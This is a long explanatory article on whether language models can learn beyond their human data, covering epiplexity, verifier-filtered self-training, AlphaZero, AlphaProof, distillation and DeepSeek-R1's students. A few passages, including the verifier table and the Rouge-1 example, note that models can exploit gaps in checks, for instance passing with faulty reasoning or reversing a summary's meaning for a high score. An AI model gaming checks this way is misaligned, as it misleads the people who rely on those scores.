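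If a 1,000-bit program leaves 50,000 bits to correct and a 6,000-bit program leaves 40,000, the second program gives the shorter total, 46,000 bits rather than 51,000. If no other program does better, the epiplexity is the length of that program, 6,000 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is the remaining 40,000 bits. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a simple repeating pattern has little of either.

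Unlike Shannon entropy, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both increase when a fixed program transforms the data. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits. For an observer who cannot break the generator, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, but the epiplexity stays very low.

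Finzi and colleagues use their measure to address three observations that seem to contradict standard theory. Synthetic data can improve models, even though fixed transformations should not be able to create information. Language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left, even though the order of the data should not affect the total information. Models can also learn skills that the data-generating process did not use, even though a model trained to predict data should at best match the process that produced them.

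Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate adds up how far the loss on each new example exceeds the final model's loss:

$$|P| \approx \sum_i \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the training example at step *i*, $P_i$ the model at that step and $P_M$ the final model. If the losses on five successive examples are 9, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, and the final model would score 4 on each, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1, or 8 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Random data give a small area because the loss never falls, and very simple data do so because it falls almost at once.

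This estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound. A more rigorous method trains a student on samples from a series of teacher models and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student at each step. It usually takes two to ten times as long and gives estimates several times smaller. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes ways to shorten the resulting code further, such as averaging successive teachers to remove noise. The estimates depend partly on the compression method, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

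Most of the information in natural data appears to be random in this sense. In CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, more than 99 per cent of the information was random. For a trillion tokens of text, the researchers' scaling-law formula implies about 11 gigabytes of structure if computing power is unlimited, or roughly 3 per cent of the total. That figure relies on the simpler estimate, so it may be several times too high.

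### What models learned from simple programs

The researchers tested the first paradox with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule, one of 256 possible, sets each cell's next value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers gave transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, a row of 64 cells and had them predict the row 48 steps later.

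| Rule | How the loss changed in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept falling as computing power increased | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that the models could learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure, but it can also create patterns that are trivial or look like noise.

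For the second paradox, the researchers trained two groups of models on the same chess games. One group read the moves and then the final position, which follows directly from them. The other read the final position first and then had to predict the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except with small amounts of compute. After further training on 50,000 examples, the two groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the group trained on the harder order was significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

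The third paradox bears on the ceiling argument, whose first premise is that a model can at best reproduce its training distribution. A novelist may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader predicting the name has to work backwards from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a mathematical version of this problem. They ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells and trained a model to predict the result. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards and hid some cells, but to predict well, the model had to work out which hidden values fitted the part of the result it had already seen.

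With *h* cells hidden, the loss settled at *h* bits, the lowest possible value. Epiplexity rose with *h*, and the computing power needed grew exponentially. The models matched the distribution without beating it, as the premise requires, but they learned a method that the data-generating program did not contain. A limit on how well a model can predict its data therefore does not limit the skills it can learn from them.

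Higher epiplexity does not always mean better understanding, though. In another test with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out the intermediate rows first. With little computing power, the direct models compressed the data better, and their epiplexity grew as they learned more about the patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the short rule that generated the data.

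The theory also has gaps. Finzi and colleagues prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, which is much slower than the growth they estimate for natural data. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography relies on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it. The researchers add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a model learns will be useful for a particular task.

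### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a clear case of a system that surpassed people without learning from their examples. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used both to look further ahead. The program played against itself, and the network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better games for training.

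AlphaZero became better at chess than the best human players. According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. The learning procedure also has a short description, so by the standard measures the finished network contains little more information than the rules, the procedure and the random numbers used in training. Finzi and colleagues argue that the network's additional structure came from computation, although they did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games.

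With unlimited computing power, a short program could replace AlphaZero's network by examining every possible continuation and choosing the best move. This search is impossible in practice because the time it requires grows exponentially with the size of the board, so AlphaZero uses a large but fast network as a substitute.

Li and colleagues would not call AlphaZero's training a closed loop, because the rules of the game determine who wins and do not change with the model. That classification is fair, but every result still follows from those fixed rules and the moves played. AlphaZero therefore refutes any version of the ceiling claim under which a system needs examples of human play to surpass people. It does not show that a language model could do the same with its own prose, since few subjects have complete rules and a program that can judge every case with little computation.

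### What still has to come from outside

Epiplexity does not make unfiltered outputs useful to the model that wrote them. Finzi and colleagues also define the measure for a learner that already has some other information, such as a trained model *m*. If the data *X* are random samples from *m*, a short program of *c* bits can simply use *m* to predict them, for a total of

$$c + H(X)$$

No program can leave fewer than $H(X)$ bits to correct on average, so the best one cannot be longer than *c* bits. If the time limit allows the learner to run *m*, its own samples therefore contain almost no new structure for it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated market crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from them, but their epiplexity can fall sharply if the learner also has the simulator's code.

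A model can learn from its own outputs when producing them took more computation than it can use for a single prediction. For example, a model might solve a problem by writing 2,000 tokens of working but fail when it has to answer immediately. Training on those answers could teach a successor to give them at once, and the successor could then use its own 2,000 tokens on a harder problem. This adds no facts about the world, but it can make the successor more capable. If the working is wrong, the successor will learn the error instead.

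The inequality still rules out learning facts that neither the data nor any signal contains. A model whose data end in 2022 could not work out which numbers a lottery drew in 2023, no matter how long it computed. But it might find a proof that nobody had written down, if the proof follows from axioms it already has.

Many scientific questions lie between these cases. Chemists could in principle use the laws of physics to calculate whether a new compound dissolves in water, but they usually run an experiment because an exact calculation would take too long. For such questions, whether a system needs an experiment depends on its computing power.

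## Filtered self-training with a verifier

The data processing inequality does not rule out improvement through filtered self-training, because the verifier's verdicts come from outside the model. How much the model improves depends on how reliable the verdicts are and how often the model produces a right answer.

### From attempts to training data

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a set of problems and a way to check answers to them.
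2. Have the current model write many answers to each problem.
3. Run the verifier on every answer and discard the ones it rejects.
4. Train on the accepted answers, starting either from the current model or from the original pre-trained one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model until its score on separate test problems stops rising.

The check in step 3 changes the distribution of the data. Suppose a verifier accepts 99 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it keeps roughly these numbers:

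| How often the model is right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

A model that is right 10 per cent of the time thus produces a training set that is about 85 per cent right, and a successor that closely imitates this set will be right far more often than the original model. The same verifier helps the weakest model in the table much less, because it accepts 20 of that model's wrong answers for every right one.

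If *p* is the share of right answers before filtering and *q* the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{φ}{ψ} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where φ is the acceptance rate for right answers and ψ the rate for wrong ones. In the example, the verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by 99/2, or 49.5. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1. It may throw away most of the data, but what remains is as inaccurate as before.

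A perfect verifier keeps only right answers, but the model still has to generate them. A model that solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts has only an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 200. If it has no chance of solving the problem, filtering leaves nothing from it to train on.

In theory, repeated rounds of filtering and training can make up for a poor start. If each new model reproduced the kept answers exactly, the weakest model in the table would improve from 0.1 per cent right answers to 4.7, then 71, then 99 per cent. That calculation assumes that the verifier makes new, random mistakes in each round, but real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. For example, a program with a bug that no test covers will pass every time. If all of the verifier's errors are like this, a second round of filtering removes nothing, and the share of right answers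 stays at 4.7 per cent.

Filtering leaves some causes of collapse in place. It doesn't change how common each correct answer to a problem is relative to the others, so a correct but unusual method stays rare and can still drop out of a finite sample. Filtering also favours easy problems. If a model attempts two problems 100 times each, and solves one 90 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent, the training set will contain about 90 answers to the first and one to the second, unless the developer limits the number per problem.

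### How good the verifier has to be

Feng and others worked out how much error filtering can tolerate in a simple case. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a generator gives each example one of two labels, a verifier discards some of the labelled examples, and a linear classifier trains on the rest. With unlimited data, the result depends on whether the generator's error rate is below a breakdown point:

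$$e^* = \frac{1}{1 + ψ/φ}$$

The breakdown point is the generator error rate at which half of the labels the verifier keeps are wrong. A classifier trained on the kept labels becomes as accurate as any classifier could be if the error rate is below this point, but learns the opposite of the right labels if it is above. For the verifier in the table, the breakdown point is 98 per cent, so a generator that is wrong 90 per cent of the time would be good enough, but one that is wrong 99 per cent of the time would not.

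In this set-up, labels that are only 85 per cent right can produce a perfect classifier. A linear classifier has to find a single dividing line that suits most of the data, so the right labels outweigh the wrong ones. A language model that imitates its training set closely would instead reproduce the wrong answers about 15 per cent of the time. The breakdown point is therefore too optimistic a guide to such a model's accuracy.

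Feng and colleagues also trained transformers to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of small matrices. After training on 200,000 solved examples, the generator came within 1 per cent of the true values in 20.2 per cent of its predictions. When beam search kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60.4 per cent of the time. The candidate the model rated most probable was right only 19.2 per cent of the time, so the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which candidate was right.

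The researchers next trained new transformers from scratch on the generator's predictions. Without a verifier, a new model did worse than the generator even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had learned from. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Other verifiers accepted every correct prediction and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the verifier accepted just over half of the wrong predictions and only about a third of the training examples were correct. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 0.80, so the theory predicts the turning point only loosely.

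Their other experiment used news summaries. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and then had it summarise all the articles. One selector kept the outputs with the highest Rouge-1 scores, which measure how many words an output shares with the human summary. A model trained on the best eighth of the outputs scored higher than a model trained on all the human summaries. However, the researchers also used Rouge-1 to test the models, so some of the gain may be specific to that score.

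Training on summaries selected by a fine-tuned Llama 3 worked about as well as training on randomly selected ones, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. A model that writes better summaries is therefore not necessarily better at verifying another model's. A model trained on summaries selected by Llama 2's own perplexity outperformed the original generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that the summaries Llama 2 selected were easy to learn from. They add that the articles also supplied new information, because the generator had been trained on only an eighth of them.

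These tests involved a single round of filtering. Over many rounds, a biased verifier can first improve a model and then make it worse, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their theory returns to linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true weights, $θ_c$, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. Points on the far side of the model's own predictions fail more often, so each round of training pulls the model towards $θ_c$. After *k* rounds,

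$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{θ}_k - θ_c\|^2 \le ρ^{2k}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{θ}_0 - θ_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

where ρ is less than 1, and the noise disappears if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. If ρ is 0.9, about 1 per cent of the original squared distance remains after 22 rounds. A stricter verifier speeds this up but does not change where the model ends up.

Suppose the true price of housing is €2,000 per square metre and the verifier's estimate is €2,050. A model that starts at €1,900 will move up past the true price, so its error first falls from €100 to zero and then grows to €50. A model that starts at €2,300 will improve until its error levels off at €50. A model that starts at €1,980 will get worse overall, with its error rising from €20 to €50.

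Yi and colleagues tested filtered self-training with a variational autoencoder first trained on 500 images of handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10 per cent of its outputs for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model had an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the digits degraded badly. The strongest verifier had been trained on the same 60,000 images. The experiment therefore shows that a verifier can pass on much of what it has learned by accepting or rejecting outputs, but the generator never did better than the model trained directly on those images. With verifiers trained on fewer images, performance plateaued early or declined.

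The theorem applies to verifiers that evaluate an answer by its distance from their own estimate. A proof checker instead accepts every valid proof, no matter how much it differs from existing proofs, so repeated filtering does not pull the model towards a verifier's estimate.

### Language models that train on their correct answers

The early experiments with language models used questions with known answers. The models were much weaker than today's, but the experiments showed both the gains from this method and where it stops working. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few examples of step-by-step reasoning and had it write its own reasoning for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, retrained the original model on it and repeated the process.

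The resulting model scored 72.5 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0 per cent. Accuracy on adding numbers of up to five digits reached 89.5 per cent after 16 rounds. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1 per cent of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt.

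Zelikman and colleagues found that the basic loop eventually stopped improving the model, because problems it never solved added nothing to the training data. They therefore gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked it to explain how to reach it. If the explanation ended in the right answer, they removed the hint and added the explanation to the training data. This brought in harder problems but exposed a weakness in the verifier, which checked only the final answer. On a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five regardless of the reasoning before it, and a hint makes it even easier to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

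Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried such hints and saw many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, so they left the hints out. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled many solutions to each problem from Google's PaLM 2 models, kept those that passed an automatic check, and fine-tuned the original model on them. The training problems were 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming exercises.

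The models improved more from training on their own checked solutions than from training on human-written ones, perhaps partly because a model can write many correct solutions to one problem. After a couple of rounds, each further round brought a smaller gain, which Singh and colleagues think may reflect overfitting to the small set of problems. That would differ from model collapse, because the model would be running out of useful problems to practise on, all of which people had collected.

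*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes a way to handle problems the model fails to solve. It is modelled on boosting, an older machine-learning technique that concentrates on the examples a system keeps getting wrong. In each round, the model attempts every problem several times. Its correct answers go into the training data, along with new answers from an outside source for the problems it failed. These new answers are not checked, and most of them can be wrong.

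If at least a share β of the outside answers is right in every round, the number of failed problems shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β each time. Amin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight on the outside answers, the model's error rate on the training problems falls to ε within about

$$\frac{\ln(2/ε) + 2}{β} + 1$$

rounds. If one outside answer in ten is right, reaching an error rate of 1 per cent takes 74 rounds. For a set of 7,000 problems, the proof also requires about 175 attempts at each problem per round.

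The theorem assumes a perfect verifier and a model that learns the proportions in its training data exactly, and it doesn't cover new problems. It also assumes that β doesn't fall as the remaining problems get harder. Amin and colleagues concede that people who solved the easiest coding problems would do much worse on the rest, but argue that an improving model helps by giving them nearly correct answers to repair.

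The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with school mathematics problems from GSM8K and short programming tasks from MBPP. The table shows accuracy on problems that were not in the training data.

| What the model trained on | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Its own unfiltered answers, 5 rounds | 15.3% | 19.4% |
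| Its own correct answers, 5 rounds | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Its own correct answers plus extra answers to failed problems, 5 rounds | 44.6% | 32.8% |

The unfiltered loop made the model worse, and filtering reversed the result. The extra answers in the last row came from the original Gemma model, which was allowed 56,000 attempts at the failed problems in each round. No person or stronger model supplied any solutions, and the dataset's answers were used only for checking. Even so, on GSM8K the model did better than one trained on human-written solutions to the same problems. But the model also had more rounds of training, and its score of 44.6 per cent is far below what a competent adult would get. This is evidence against the idea that human examples are always the best training material, but it doesn't show a model surpassing people.

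The programming results also bear on whether filtering teaches new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. After five rounds of filtering alone, Gemma's first-attempt success on the training tasks rose from 22.7 to 62.6 per cent, but the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 69.8 to 69.0 per cent. It had become much more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve and had gained almost nothing on the rest. With the extra answers, the share solved in 32 attempts rose to 84.0 per cent. On GSM8K, filtering alone increased the share solved in eight attempts from 62.6 to 72.8 per cent, so the effect varies with the task.

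Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies the same selection to the model's updates, without building a separate dataset. Li and colleagues describe weighting each attempt by its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that problem. If one attempt in 20 passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.05. The successful attempt then has a weight of 0.95, and each failure has a weight of −0.05. Training makes the successful program more likely and the failures slightly less likely. If all 20 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek-R1, one of Olmo 3's two teachers, acquired much of its reasoning ability through this kind of training.

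### Proofs and programs without human solutions

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, an early case of a system trained without any human solutions. It combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as an extra point, and the engine works out what follows from them. Few human proofs exist in a form that such a program can check, so the developers generated 100 million training examples by computer. A deduction engine can derive true statements about a random diagram, which yields each theorem together with its proof.

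AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The average gold medallist solved 25.9, according to DAIR.AI's summary, *AlphaGeometry*. The best earlier program solved 10, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry*. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that an improved version has since performed at the level of a gold medallist.

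AlphaGeometry was trained entirely on synthetic data, but the data came from fixed rules of deduction rather than an earlier version of the language model, so errors could not build up from one model to the next. The system is good evidence that synthetic data can support expert performance, but weaker evidence on whether a language model can learn from its own attempts.

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, comes closer to filtered self-training. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software checks every step (Hubert, Mehta et al., *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, *Nature*, 2025). According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, another AI system first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Reinforcement learning then trained AlphaProof to find proofs that Lean would accept.

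This arrangement tolerates translation errors well. A faulty translation may turn a problem into a different one, but if AlphaProof proves the new statement, the proof is still valid and useful for practice. The statements do not need human proofs, so the supply of training problems can grow much faster than the supply of worked solutions.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, for a combined score equivalent to a silver medal. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. People had written the original million problems, and the translation system, based on Google's Gemini, had learned from human text. AlphaProof therefore relied heavily on human work, but it did not need a worked solution for each problem it practised on.

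Olympiad problems have human solutions, so solving them does not take a system past what people know. Li and colleagues list FunSearch, LegoNE and AlphaEvolve among systems that have found improved algorithms, with solvers or formal proofs certifying the results. Some of the certified guarantees are better than those of the best algorithms people had designed. FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) keep their language models fixed and search for better programs by generating, scoring and revising them, so their discoveries did not come from training on model outputs. But they show that a verifier can select answers that no human example contained, which a developer could then add to a training set.

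Li and colleagues also point to work on kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on computer chips. A test checks whether a new kernel gives correct results, and a timer measures its speed. These measurements can identify the fastest version even if no programmer has written one as fast.

### Whether the verifier is human knowledge in disguise

A critic could reply that people built all these verifiers. On this view, a test suite or proof checker is human knowledge in another form, and a model that trains with it has merely absorbed that knowledge. The force of this objection depends on what people had to know to build the check:

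| Check | What people supply | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer to every problem | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Software tests | Examples of what the program should do | Bugs that no test covers |
| Proof checker | Axioms, rules of inference and the statement to prove | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Timer with a correctness test | A clock and a set of test inputs | A program that is fast only on those inputs |

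The objection is largely right when the verifier uses an answer key. Someone had to solve every problem in GSM8K before Gemma could train on it this way. In the eigenvalue experiment, the verifier compared each prediction with the exact solution, so the new transformer could not become more accurate than the program that calculated those solutions. But an answer key doesn't have to include the reasoning. GPT-J had to write its own explanations, and Gemma improved on problems whose answers were not used in its training.

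The other three checks do not require anyone to know the answer. A head teacher can confirm within minutes that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, without knowing how to construct a timetable for 1,000 pupils. Lean can check the proof of a theorem that no mathematician has proved, using the same rules it applies to a school exercise. People supplied those rules, so a model that learns with Lean's help depends on human knowledge. But the rules do not limit the model to proofs that people already know, just as the rules of chess did not limit AlphaZero to human play.

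The objection therefore shows that a model cannot improve without outside help, but not that it cannot go beyond human data. To establish that, the critic would have to show that a verifier can recognise only the kinds of answer people have already found. This is plausible for a judge that learned from human examples what good answers look like, but it is false for a proof checker.

The reply to the objection is also limited to tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Feng and colleagues argue that ranking answers is simpler than writing them, and Amin and colleagues make a similar assumption about many applications. Checking is clearly easier for arithmetic and for code with good tests, but a new scientific theory can be much harder to check than to propose.

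### Where reliable checks are missing

Yi and colleagues note that many important training settings have no reliable reward function. Their examples are image quality and open-ended writing, which a single number can capture only subjectively. Two competent editors may disagree about a short story without either making an error that a program could detect.

In other fields, a right answer exists but takes too long or costs too much to find. Finding out whether a new drug is safe may take years of trials. A developer cannot score forecasts about 2040 until 2040, and a historian may never find the document that would settle a dispute. Software is only partly checkable, because tests are a poor measure of whether another programmer can maintain it.

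Developers can use a partial check instead, but the model may then learn to exploit the gap between the check and the real goal. Rouge-1, for example, scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. If the human summary reads "The council did not approve the plan" and the model writes "The council did approve the plan", the model's version scores about 92 per cent, although it reverses the meaning. Trained judges and majority votes can cover many more subjects, but they may share the model's mistakes.

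Training on checkable problems might also improve a model at other tasks. Singh and colleagues found gains on Big-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks not used in the training. But those tasks also have definite answers, so the result is weak evidence that such training would improve essays, political advice or research strategy.

Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that it is worth proving. A system that chose its own theorems could fill its training data with millions of trivial ones whose proofs all pass Lean's check.

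## Distillation and synthetic pre-training data

In distillation, a student model trains on complete worked answers from another model, the teacher. These can give it far more detailed help than a verifier, which only marks the model's own answers as pass or fail. A weak student can learn a great deal this way without reading any more human text, but the teacher usually already had the abilities that the student gains.

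### What the student receives

In the simplest form of distillation, a teacher *T* writes an answer *y* to each prompt *x*, and the student *S* learns to predict that answer one token at a time. Its loss is

$$L_{text} = -\sum_t \log S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim T$$

A developer who runs the teacher can also record the probability it gave to every possible token at each position. The student then learns to match all of them:

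$$L_{prob} = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

With unlimited text, both losses are lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, but the student learns more per example from the teacher's probabilities than from sampled text. Suppose the teacher gives "glad" a 70 per cent probability of being the next word, "happy" 29.9 per cent and "blithe" 0.1 per cent. The recorded probabilities cover all three words, while a sampled continuation contains only one of them, and "blithe" might not appear in 1,000 samples.

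Recording the teacher's probabilities removes part of the sampling error that drives model collapse. Some error remains because the teacher still has to write the passages, and it may never write about some subjects. Companies that sell access to a model often return only text, so outsiders usually have to train on samples.

Developers can also combine the teacher's outputs with ordinary training data. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) describes a training objective that adds the student's error on that data to its difference from the teacher. The review's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a student of the language model BERT. DistilBERT was 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster than BERT but less capable, keeping 97 per cent of its language understanding.

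### Why a fixed teacher does not cause collapse

In the house-price example, the first model had an expected error of 0.1, and replacement raised this to 1.0 by the tenth generation. If ten modellers all learn from the first model's predictions instead of from one another's, all ten have the same expected error of 0.2, half from the first model and half from the modeller's own sample. With more predictions to learn from, their error falls towards the first model's 0.1, but not below it.

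Wu, Zhou and Su extend this reasoning to networks of models in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). They draw an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's outputs. They count sources of human data and models that no longer change as stable. A model that keeps training collapses if no chain of arrows reaches it from a stable source, or if it learns, directly or indirectly, from a model in that position.

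Collapse here means that

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{r_t}{r_t^*} = \infty$$

where $r_t$ is the model's error after round *t* and $r_t^*$ is the error it would have had after training on the same number of real examples. A model avoids collapse if this ratio stays below some fixed limit.

A model can meet this condition even if all its training data are synthetic. For instance, if one model learns from human data and a fixed teacher, and a second learns only from the first, neither collapses. But three models that train only on one another's outputs do collapse, and so does any model that keeps learning from them, even if most of its own data are real.

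A small change to the network of models can cause collapse. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, four students learn from a fixed teacher and from one another, and none collapses. If the teacher then starts to train only on one student's outputs, all five models collapse, including a student that also trains on human data throughout.

The proofs cover linear regression and, for large samples, a broader class of methods that choose the parameters with the lowest average loss. They describe what happens after infinitely many rounds and assume that every source keeps at least a fixed share of the training data. Even a badly trained teacher counts as stable once its developers stop changing it, and its students will learn its mistakes. The result removes one reason to expect decline, but it doesn't imply that a student will do better than its sources.

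Models can still gain from one another if they started with different data. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) studied developers who reuse their original data and add text generated by all the developers' models. A model could pick up concepts that had been only in another developer's private data. The models also became more alike on the tasks they shared. Training on shared text spreads habits and errors as well as knowledge.

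### Copying a chatbot's style

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers began to fine-tune small open models on its answers, and some reported that these models almost matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

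On tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The conference version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), also compares this broad imitation with imitation aimed at a single task. The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, and the summaries are scored by word overlap with human-written ones.

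| Further training | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| ChatGPT outputs for the task in question | 27 | 33.6 |
| (ChatGPT itself) | 31 | 39.9 |

After being trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly, the model sounded like ChatGPT but answered fewer questions correctly than before. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the imitation model's did too in 81 per cent of cases, up from 13 per cent before training. A second answer from ChatGPT also contained a list 83 per cent of the time. Crowd workers who did not check the facts could easily mistake this resemblance for ability.

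Gudibande and colleagues argue that models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. If the teacher's answers rely on facts the student never learned, the student may learn to guess. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

The study is good evidence against cheap, general imitation, but not against distillation as a whole. Training on just 6,000 generated questions and answers closed about 64 per cent of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions. The 2023 preprint called imitation a "false promise". The 2024 version was milder, saying that imitation teaches models to follow instructions and avoid toxic replies, but it still described imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the system they copy.

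### DeepSeek-R1's students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models distilled from R1's training data. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this dataset had 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from a version of R1 partway through its training and kept only the correct ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek reused some of these examples from an earlier model.

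The students started from open models by other companies. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one based on Meta's Llama 3.1. The sixth was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the examples without reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model was right on its first attempt. AIME is an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

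| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
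| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin but was well behind it in science and programming. Distillation had transferred most of R1's reasoning ability to models that were much cheaper to run, though none of them matched R1 on any of these tests.

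DeepSeek's distillation differed from the earlier ChatGPT imitations in several ways. Its examples average 5,355 tokens and total about 4.3 billion, 29 times the size of the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. About three-quarters of the examples concern mathematics and programming, so the training was closer to their targeted imitation than to their broad imitation. The base models were also stronger, and the solutions showed reasoning steps that a student model could apply to new problems.

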